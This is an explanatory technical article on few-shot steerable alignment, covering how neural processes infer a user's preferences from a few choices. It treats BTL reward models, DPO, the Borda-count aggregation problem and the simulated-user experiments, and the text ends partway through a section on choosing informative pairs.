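# Few-Shot Steerable Alignment: Inferring a User's Preferences from a Few Choices with Neural Processes

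## Why one reward model fails users who disagree

Few-shot steerable alignment adapts a language model, or the reward model that scores its outputs, to one person using about ten of that person's choices. Katarzyna Kobalczyk, Claudio Fanconi, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge published the method in December 2024 as *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, and it was an oral presentation at the Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The method is a form of preference learning, which uses machine learning to infer what people want from their choices. Most preference learning for language models fits one scoring function to everybody's choices. This works when people broadly agree, but when they disagree, the function may not describe any one person's preferences.

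### How language models learn from choices

The training data consists of preference pairs. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the one they prefer. The dataset stores the prompt, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. People often find this far easier than giving calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

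To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a number, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with weights $\phi$, which training adjusts to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset.

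Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well. Here the language model is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

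$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses like those of the reference model, so its scores become unreliable far from them. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

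Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The BTL formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for rewards. The stand-in, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, is the implicit reward. Write $s_w$ for the implicit reward of the winner and $s_l$ for that of the loser. The loss for one pair is then

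$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

which is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards put in. Minimising the loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is still a BTL fit, only in different variables, so it inherits whatever goes wrong with BTL.

### One score for two kinds of user

Suppose half of all users prefer response A to response B, the other half prefer B to A, and the data doesn't show which group made each choice. If $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the average loss is $-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d = 0$. The fitted model therefore gives A and B the same reward and predicts users' choices correctly 50% of the time. More data of the same kind will not help. Every user has a definite preference, so a model that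 was also given the user's group could predict every choice correctly.

The problem is harder to notice when the split is uneven. If 80% of users prefer A, the fitted reward difference is $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the model correctly gives a random user an 80% chance of preferring A. But when it is used to predict individual choices, it predicts A for everyone. Its overall accuracy of 80% looks respectable, even though it is wrong for every user in the minority.

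In both cases the fit describes the population perfectly and fails only on individuals. With three or more responses, it can get the population wrong too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of people who each follow a BTL model does not in general follow any single BTL model. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the BTL model closest to the population's real choice probabilities, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

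*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context, defined as anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions an annotator was following, and inconsistency from one judgement to the next. The paper describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. When asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most say no, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they depend on. Fitting the reward model better to anonymous comparisons cannot reliably correct this, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

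Hidden context can also affect which questions people ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about niche topics and to like technically detailed answers. If users write their own prompts, the detailed answers to niche questions in a reward model's training data are rated mainly by people who like them, and the data contain little evidence of how lay readers would rate the same answers.

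### The Borda count result

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single BTL model fitted to choices from users who disagree ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. At the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted win rates for an option must add up to the same total as its observed win rates. That predicted total rises with the option's reward, so an option with a higher average win rate gets a higher reward.

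Take three responses. Suppose 60% of users rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The share of users who prefer each response in each comparison is then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of users prefer A to every other option. Its fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A and 1.55 higher than for C, so it predicts that only 42% of users prefer A to B.

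B could be defended as a sensible consensus, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of users rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule is known to sometimes favour broad second-choice acceptability over an intense majority preference. C's effect on the result seems harder to defend. C is nobody's favourite, but without it A would beat B by 60 to 40. The rule also rewards strategic answers. If just over a fifth of all users, all of whom favour A, falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would drop below 0.6 and A would win.

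The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of options, and a reward function that can give any option any value. The last assumption matters because, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, a linear reward model cannot reproduce the Borda ranking.

The assumption of uniform sampling matters more in practice. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to any way of sampling responses, where a response's win rate becomes an average weighted by how often each competing response is sampled. In the example above, A overtakes B once C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. This happens even though users' preferences stay the same, and infinite data would not prevent it. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found the same sensitivity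 in real opinions: on a Pew Research Center survey question about buying an electric car, a modest change in the sampling mix changed the top-ranked answer.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They observe that real datasets usually hold at most one person's label for each pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. They prove that a BTL fit to such data ranks first any response that wins all its recorded comparisons. This supports the fitting procedure, but the "majority" in each comparison is now one person, so the data don't show where users disagree, and the result depends on who labelled each pair. If one random user labels each pair in the example, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.40 and A wins both of its own with probability 0.36. Otherwise the labels form a cycle and there is no winner.

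*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, presented at ICML 2026, proves that the Borda rule still violates key fairness conditions from voting theory with the penalty for moving away from the reference model included.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning (DPL), which replaces the single reward for each option with a probability distribution over rewards. In the simpler of their two versions the network outputs a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$ for each option $a$. The gap between the rewards of two options $a$ and $b$ then has mean $m = \hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b)$ and variance $v$, the sum of the two squared standard deviations. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

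$$-\log \Phi\big(m / \sqrt{v}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so $\Phi(m/\sqrt{v})$ is the probability that $a$ has the higher reward. The spread stands for disagreement caused by hidden context, and it need not shrink as data accumulate. A summary statistic, $r^2$, gives the share of all variation in reward that the visible text accounts for, so a low value is a sign that something unrecorded is driving people's choices.

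They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With the criterion hidden from the model, $r^2$ was 0.53, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness half alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, so DPL did detect that two criteria had been mixed. They also used the spread to rank responses to jailbreak prompts, which are built to draw harmful answers out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A second version of DPL, which spreads probability over a grid of reward values, reduced this to 13.4% when they ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of each distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they ranked by the mean instead, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often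 than the ordinary model, so the benefit came from using the pessimistic estimate.

DPL can't personalise its predictions, though, because its network takes only a prompt and a response as input, with no information about the user. In the 50/50 example, it would give A and B equal means and, if comparisons with other responses revealed the split, wide spreads. Its output would be the same even for a user who had chosen A-like responses ten times in a row. The loss also treats the rewards of the two options as independent draws, which discards the most useful fact about them, that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

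### Steering as opposed to compromise

One goal for a model whose users disagree is a single policy that treats everyone fairly. Shirali and colleagues conclude that the natural target for such a policy is the average reward across types of user, which nobody can learn from anonymous comparisons. Standard RLHF may come closer to that target than the Borda examples suggest. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, also from ICML 2026, proves that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible single model when the training responses resemble what the model produced before RLHF, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

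Even the best compromise leaves some users poorly served. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse taste, and the third mildly prefers medium length. The fair policy produces long and short summaries equally often, so readers with strong tastes regularly get the length they value at 0. DPO, following Borda count, favours medium length, which neither of these groups much wants. The limits of compromise are a stronger argument for personalisation than the oddities of Borda count, because they would remain even if preferences were aggregated perfectly.

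The other aim is steerable pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if its response to a prompt faithfully reflects whichever of those attributes it is given. An attribute might be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. The paper distinguishes this from Overton pluralism, where the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and from distributional pluralism, where its answers are as varied as those of a given population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model is steered towards one user's values.

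Steering also has drawbacks. Someone must decide which attributes a model may reflect, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes encourage stereotyping. Inferring preferences from a person's own choices probably reduces the risk of stereotyping, since it uses no group label. But controlling which attributes the model reflects may become harder, because an inferred preference has no name to check against a list of forbidden ones. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy can be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

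Kobalczyk and colleagues aim to make alignment steerable using training data that contain only choices grouped by the person who made them, with no record of their reasons. Many earlier approaches, *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* notes, need costly datasets labelled by objective and several separately trained models. Here, a neural process, a network trained to generalise from small sets of observations, must infer each user's preferences from their choices. Given a few choices from a new user, called the context pairs, the method should predict which response that user would pick in other pairs, called the target pairs, and make the language model write responses that the user would pick.

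## How to build the conditional reward model and language model

The training data need to record which choices came from the same person, which many preference datasets don't do. Each user also needs enough pairs to split, because the model learns by predicting some of a person's choices from others. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* uses 20 pairs from a user at each training step of its reward model, so a dataset with four or five choices per person would need a smaller split.

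### A reward function for every user

The method assumes that each user's choices follow a BTL model with that user's own reward function, $r(y; z)$. To keep the formulas short, $y$ now includes the prompt. The vector $z$ represents whatever makes this user's choices differ from other users' choices. Picking a user at random therefore means drawing a reward function from a probability distribution over functions, which is called a stochastic process.

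Given a set $C$ of context pairs, the exact probability that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid C) = \int \sigma\big(r(y_1; z) - r(y_2; z)\big)\, p(z \mid C)\, dz$$

The integral averages the probability that a user would pick $y_1$ over every possible kind of user, weighting each kind by how plausible it is given the choices in $C$. It can't be computed directly because both the reward functions and the distribution of $z$ are unknown.

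A neural process learns to approximate a function's values at new points from a handful of observed ones. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this on many small tasks, each with a different underlying function. The trained network can then handle a new task in one pass, with no retraining. The classical tool for this job, the Gaussian process, conditions on the observations exactly, but someone has to specify in advance how a function's values at different inputs relate to each other, and the running time grows with the cube of the number of points. Speed hardly matters with ten pairs. It matters more here that the network learns from data how one choice helps predict another, because that relationship would be very hard to write down by hand.

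Neural processes come in two versions. In *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), the observations determine a probability distribution over $z$, and each draw from it gives a different function that could have produced them. In the conditional version, the observations determine a single vector. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose the single vector for simplicity. Calling it $z_C$, the prediction becomes

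$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid C) \approx \sigma\big(r(y_1; z_C) - r(y_2; z_C)\big)$$

Training can then use the ordinary BTL loss, with no sampling and no extra term to control the shape of a distribution, but the model cannot measure its uncertainty about the user. Suppose half of all users prefer A to B and E to F, and the other half have both preferences reversed. Before seeing any choices, the exact model gives every response a 50% chance, but it also implies that anyone who picks A will pick E. The single-vector model can match the 50% figures, but it treats the two choices as independent, so it gives a 25% chance to a user picking A and F, which no user does. It also gives the same output for a user who is indifferent between A and B as for one who has a strong preference that the model can't yet infer. This matters if the system chooses which pair to show next, because the useful pairs are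 those on which plausible users would disagree.

The single vector is also limiting because it produces only one BTL model for any given context, and one BTL model generally can't describe a mixture of users exactly. When the context pairs are consistent with several kinds of user, NP-BTL can at best fit one compromise to all of them, with the Borda-count behaviour of an ordinary reward model. With no context pairs, it is an ordinary reward model. *Conditional Neural Processes* contains a visual example of this kind of averaging. Given a single black pixel from the edge of a handwritten digit, the network predicted the average of all the digits in its training data. The problem gets smaller as the context narrows the possibilities to users who agree with each other.

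### From context pairs to one vector

Before training, Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, processes each prompt and response. Its internal state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, is the response's embedding. The weights of Llama-3-8B stay frozen, so a developer can compute the embeddings once and store them. The encoder represents a context pair by placing the winner's embedding before the loser's, so swapping the two would describe the opposite preference.

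The order of the pairs themselves should not matter, and neither should their number. The main text of *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* gets both properties from this formula for $n$ context pairs:

$$z_C = h_2\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1(y_{w,j},\, y_{l,j})\Big)$$

The first network, $h_1$, turns each pair into a vector. The average of these vectors doesn't depend on their order, and it has the same number of entries whether there are two pairs or ten. The second network, $h_2$, turns the average into $z_C$. This design is a Deep Set. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that, when the possible elements are countable (as texts are), a function of a set ignores order exactly when it can be computed by transforming each element, adding the results and transforming the total. So pooling does not in principle rule out any order-free way of reading a user's choices. The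 theorem doesn't guarantee that a vector of 256 numbers is large enough in practice, or that training will find the right transformations.

For text, the appendix gives a different formula. A linear layer compresses each pair from 8,192 numbers to 256, a self-attention layer adjusts each pair's vector in light of the others, and the encoder sums the results instead of averaging them. Summing preserves information about the number of pairs, so the model can respond more strongly to repeated evidence. With an average, ten identical choices would produce the same $z_C$ as one. But sums also grow with the number of pairs, so a model trained on at most ten may behave unpredictably when it receives thirty. Zaheer and colleagues found that a summing network trained on sets of up to ten digits handled sets of up to 100 much better than networks that read the digits in sequence, but their task was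 to add the digits together, which suits a summing network unusually well.

When an eleventh pair arrives, the encoder in both versions recomputes its summary of the user instead of updating it by the rules of conditional probability. Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, studied this shortcut in networks that average their observations and predict a normal distribution, measuring how far a prediction moves when one more observation joins the context. Young proved that the worst case shrinks with the square of the context size. With the constants in the simplest bound set to 1, it is 0.125 nats (a unit of information) at three observations, 0.017 at ten and 0.0002 at a hundred. Young concludes that the inconsistency is most severe below ten observations, which is where NP-BTL operates. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it sounds, because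 the measure counts every change in a prediction, including the correct ones. Young points out that a model that scored zero would be ignoring new evidence.

### Scoring a response

The decoder takes one response at a time. A small network shortens the response's embedding $e$ to 256 numbers, and a second small network reads the result alongside $z_C$ and outputs the reward:

$$r(y; z_C) = \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(\mathrm{MLP}_1(e),\; z_C\big)$$

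An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain feed-forward network, here with two layers. The second network has to be nonlinear. If it were linear, $z_C$ would add the same amount to the reward of every response, and that amount would cancel when the BTL formula subtracts one reward from another. The model would then predict the same choices for every user. Because each response has its own score, the predictions for one user form a consistent ranking without cycles.

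### Training

Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a user at random.
2. Draw a set of target pairs from that user's choices, and a set of context pairs from among the targets.
3. Compute $z_C$ from the context pairs, score both responses in every target pair, and add up $-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w; z_C) - r(y_l; z_C)\big)$ over the targets.
4. Adjust the weights of the encoder and decoder together to reduce this loss.

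The number of context pairs varies at random from 0 to 10. A model trained only with ten pairs could perform poorly for a user who has made two choices. Including zero teaches the model a sensible default for a new user. The context pairs are drawn from the target pairs, as in the original neural process papers, so the model also learns to reproduce the choices it has just seen. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only on target pairs outside the context.

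In this example, a user always picks the more honest response, but the model isn't told this. A training step draws 20 of the user's pairs as targets and uses three of those 20 as context. The encoder turns the three context pairs into three vectors of 256 numbers and combines them to produce $z_C$. The decoder then scores all 40 target responses using the same $z_C$. If the chosen response in one of the 17 unseen pairs gets a reward 0.4 higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the user's choice a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If the chosen response in another unseen pair gets a reward 1.0 lower than the rejected one, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The second pair produces a correction almost twice as strong, which passes back through the decoder into the encoder.

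The next user might prefer the more helpful response and make the opposite choice on the same pair. No fixed score can fit both choices, so the encoder must give the two users different vectors to reduce the loss on both. The model thus learns to separate types of user without being given labels for them.

Each update averages over 64 users with the same number of context pairs. Training on text stops after at most 450 updates, and the developers keep the weights that did best on separate validation data. A full run of 450 updates includes 28,800 draws of a user and 576,000 target choices, taken from a pool of 28,763 training pairs. Each pair therefore appears about 20 times, with different users choosing different winners. This repetition is possible because the users are simulated. Real people seldom judge the same pair, so a model trained on their choices would have to rely more on similarities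 between texts.

### Steering the language model itself

NP-DPO uses the same kind of encoder, but $z_C$ now changes how a language model writes. The model is gemma-2b, the smaller of the two models in Google's first Gemma release, and $z_C$ acts on it through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique for answering questions about images. One network processed the question and rescaled the internal features of another network that processed the image. Among methods trained only on images, questions and answers, it cut the best previous error rate on a standard test from 4.5% to 2.3%. This is good evidence that simple rescaling can redirect a network, although steering a language model towards a person's taste is a different task.

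In NP-DPO the rescaling happens at every attention block, the part of each layer where the language model combines information from different positions in the text. If $o_m$ is the output of block $m$, the modified output is

$$o'_m = \gamma_m(z_C) \cdot o_m + \beta_m(z_C)$$

where the multiplication goes feature by feature. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave a feature unchanged, a scale of 0 switches it off, and a negative scale reverses it. The shift $\beta_m(z_C)$ is a vector that depends on the user. It is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$, a single fixed number that multiplies the log ratio in the implicit reward and equals 0.05 here. Scaling a block's output is equivalent to scaling rows of the last weight matrix in the block, which is why Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the method as conditioning the model's parameters.

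The appendix describes $\gamma_m$ and $\beta_m$ as linear maps from 256 numbers to 4,096, which does not fit gemma-2b. The model's layers are 2,048 features wide, according to its technical report, *Gemma* (2024), so the scale and shift vectors should each have 2,048 entries when rebuilding the system with gemma-2b. The figure of 4,096 might refer to the two vectors together, or it might be the width of the Llama embeddings, carried over by mistake. With 2,048 entries per vector, the maps have about 19 million weights across the model's 18 layers, less than 1% of the size of gemma-2b. It would be sensible to start them at a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so that the language model begins with its original behaviour.

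The loss is the DPO loss with the user's context added to the policy. Writing the prompt $x$ separately again, the implicit reward of a response is

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and each target pair contributes $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, as before. The reference model has no access to $C$, so every user's version of the policy answers to the same starting point. One loss trains the encoder, the scale and shift maps and the language model together.

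To save memory, Kobalczyk and colleagues train the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each as a product of two thinner matrices. Their rank of 512 is high, so the correction to a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has half as many weights as the matrix itself. All users share these corrections, and only the scales and shifts differ between users.

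*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* calls the FiLM design "just a prototype solution" and suggests looking for a more parameter-efficient one. FiLM's limited expressiveness may be a bigger concern than its number of weights. It can turn each feature up or down but can't combine features in new ways for a particular user, whereas even a rank-512 LoRA correction to just one weight matrix per layer would have about 38 million weights. One possible replacement is a network that generates LoRA corrections. Abdalla, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a compact version called Zhyper, which generates them from a text description of the desired behaviour. A builder would have to replace that description with a vector inferred from the user's choices.

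### Settings, cost and which model to choose

The main settings for the text experiments are as follows.

| | NP-BTL | NP-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score for a response | The response itself |
| Context pairs in training | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| Target pairs per user | 20 | 8 (main text) or 9 (appendix) |
| Batch size | 64 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Maximum text length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |

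NP-DPO uses fewer pairs because memory is limited. Training on each target pair requires running gemma-2b on two full responses and keeping the intermediate results for the weight update. The context pairs enter as stored embeddings and use very little memory, but they are drawn from the target pairs, so a small target set allows only a few. All the experiments fit on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The instructions with the published code, *Towards Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (fanconic), specify 80 GB of GPU memory and about 85 GB of storage for the language-model experiments.

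Scoring one response for a user with $n$ context pairs takes $n$ passes through the encoder and one through the decoder. The system can store $z_C$, which is 256 numbers, and reuse it until the user makes another choice. For NP-BTL, these passes are a small part of the total compute, because Llama-3-8B must first process every new response to produce its embedding. NP-DPO needs Llama-3-8B only when a user supplies new context pairs, but the published design still requires keeping this 8-billion-parameter model available to steer one with about 2.5 billion.

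NP-BTL is the better choice when the builder can't change the language model, for example because it is available only through a paid service. The system can generate several responses, score them by the user's inferred preferences and show the best one. The same reward model can also be used with a new language model later, though its scores will be less reliable if the new responses differ greatly from its training data. But the system has to generate several responses for every answer, and it might not produce one that suits the user.

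NP-DPO is the better choice when the builder controls the weights and wants the first response to fit the user, without the delay of generating and ranking alternatives. It takes more compute to train, and the builder has to train again after replacing the underlying language model. Since both methods learn from the same kind of data, a cautious builder could train NP-BTL first. If ten choices don't help NP-BTL predict a user's other choices, there is little reason to expect NP-DPO to do better with six.

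## What the experiments show and which choices reveal a user's preferences

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their models on simulated users so that they could set each user's true preferences in advance and compare them with the models' predictions. The models adapted to users from a few choices in all of these tests, but how well they adapted depended heavily on which pairs the user had judged.

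### Two kinds of user choosing between numbers

The first test uses numbers instead of text, which makes it easy to work out how well a perfect model would do. Each option is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. Every user's reward is $y$ for options up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the reward is $2y$ for half of the users and $1-y$ for the other half. Users always pick the option with the higher reward. For example, both types pick 0.4 over 0.3, but when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the first type picks 0.9 and the second picks 0.6.

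A pair that two types of user would rank in opposite order is called a conflicting pair. Half of all random pairs conflict here, so a model that knows nothing about the user can get at most 75% right: every pair on which the types agree, and half of the others. (The appendix of *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* gives the range of $y$ as −1 to 1. In that case only an eighth of pairs would conflict and the baseline would be about 94%, so anyone repeating the test should use 0 to 1.)

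A model given both reward functions could identify the user from the first conflicting pair. The chance that $n$ random pairs include no conflicting pair is $0.5^n$, and in that case the model's accuracy would still be 75%. The right-hand column below comes from this calculation, not from the paper.

| Context pairs | NP-BTL accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
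| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

NP-BTL gets more accurate with more pairs, but after five pairs it is only about as accurate as a perfect model would be after two. Training lasted for at most 50 updates, so longer training might close some of the gap. The ordinary BTL model learned a flat reward for options above 0.5, which matches neither type of user. DPL detected that users disagreed about these options but couldn't adapt to either type.

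### Users who want helpfulness and users who want honesty

The main test uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Half of the simulated users always pick the more helpful response, and the other half always pick the more honest one. Kobalczyk and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two groups disagree, which left 28,763 for training and 3,509 for testing. NP-BTL and NP-DPO receive only the texts and the choices.

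Kobalczyk and colleagues compared NP-BTL with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices, and with two reward models that each learned from only one type of user. The two specialised models show the accuracy NP-BTL could reach if it always identified the user correctly. The ordinary model averaged 50% accuracy, as expected with an even split between the two types of user. NP-BTL improved with more context pairs, and with ten it nearly matched the specialised models. The implicit rewards of NP-DPO followed a similar pattern. When the researchers plotted the vectors $z_C$ in two dimensions, the two types of user formed separate clusters, which became clearer with more context pairs.

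Keeping only conflicting pairs makes a user's preference easier to infer. On every pair in the data, a user who wants honesty picks the response that a user who wants helpfulness rejects. The encoder therefore only has to determine which of the two the user wants, and a single choice would be enough if it had the scores. Accuracy kept rising beyond one pair because the model can't reliably tell from the text which response is more helpful, and extra pairs help average out its mistakes.

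A second version adds users who always pick the more truthful response. Kobalczyk and colleagues kept only the pairs on which one type of user disagrees with the other two, leaving 27,475 for training. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right two thirds of the time, so the 50% baseline no longer applies. With ten pairs, NP-BTL matched the three specialised models. The clusters for honesty and truthfulness were less distinct, probably because these two similar qualities lead to many of the same choices.

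The last version replaces fixed user types with a continuous range. Each user's reward is a randomly weighted average of the helpfulness and honesty scores, or of these two and truthfulness. NP-BTL's accuracy improved with more context across the whole range of weights. This is the best evidence that the method can do more than sort people into a few groups, although the random weighting favours extreme users. With two qualities, about 41% of users put at least 90% of the weight on one.

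### How much one choice reveals

Most pairs outside these filtered datasets don't conflict, since a helpful response is often honest too. To see how much this matters, suppose each response has two normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$. Half of the users always pick the response with the higher first score, and the other half always pick the one with the higher second score. For this simple case, Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how often the best possible guess about a user's type would be wrong after seeing one choice.

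A choice reveals the user's type if the chosen response scores higher on only one of the two qualities. If it scores higher on both, either type would have chosen it, so a guess at the user's type is wrong half the time. The overall error rate is therefore half the probability that one response scores higher on both qualities.

To find that probability, subtract one response's scores from the other's. The two differences are also normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, and the chance that both are positive is $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(\rho)/(2\pi)$, a standard result. The chance that both are negative is the same. Adding the two and halving the total gives

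$$\text{error after one choice} = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

The share of conflicting pairs, where the scores favour different responses, is $c = \tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Substituting this into the formula gives an error of $(1-c)/2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Conflicting pairs $c$ | Error after one choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 75% | 12.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
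| 0.7 | 25% | 37.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

The paper considers only one choice, but the same reasoning applies to $n$ independent choices by a user who never makes mistakes. The choices fail to reveal the user's type only if none of the $n$ pairs conflict, which happens with probability $(1-c)^n$, so the error is $(1-c)^n/2$. If a quarter of the pairs conflict ($c = 0.25$), the error is 37.5% after one choice, 11.9% after five and 2.8% after ten. Ten random pairs are then enough to tell two types of user apart, as long as the model can interpret each choice correctly.

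A low conflict rate also makes the model harder to train. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained three versions of NP-BTL on UltraFeedback pairs with conflict rates of 50%, 75% and 100%. They tested each version on conflicting target pairs while varying the conflict rate in the context. All three were less accurate when fewer of the context pairs conflicted. The version trained at 50% was significantly less accurate than the other two, which suggests that it had not learned to distinguish the two types as well.

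Preferences may be even harder to infer from ordinary data because fewer pairs force a choice between qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction following across UltraFeedback. If the scores were normally distributed, one response would be more truthful and the other better at following instructions in about 28% of pairs, well below the lowest rate in the text experiment. Their test of an ordinary reward model shows how this problem can go unnoticed. They simulated users who cared about both qualities and raised the correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

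### Finding pairs that divide users

A builder can increase the share of conflicting pairs by generating more varied responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models. People's values varied far more than the models' responses. When a model generated four separate responses to an everyday prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single request raised the average to 60%.

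Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards particular values and used an AI judge to compare their responses with those of the original models. The fine-tuned models won only about half the time when trained on separately generated responses, but about 70–90% of the time when trained on the varied responses. Their Community Alignment dataset, built with varied responses, has a median of 67 comparisons per person, more than the 20 pairs per user that NP-BTL uses at each training step.

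Once there is a pool of varied pairs, the system still has to decide which ones to show a new user. A common approach is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. For a pair of responses, let $p_u$ be the probability that a plausible user $u$ picks the first one, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_u$ over all plausible users. The gain is

$$H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_u), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

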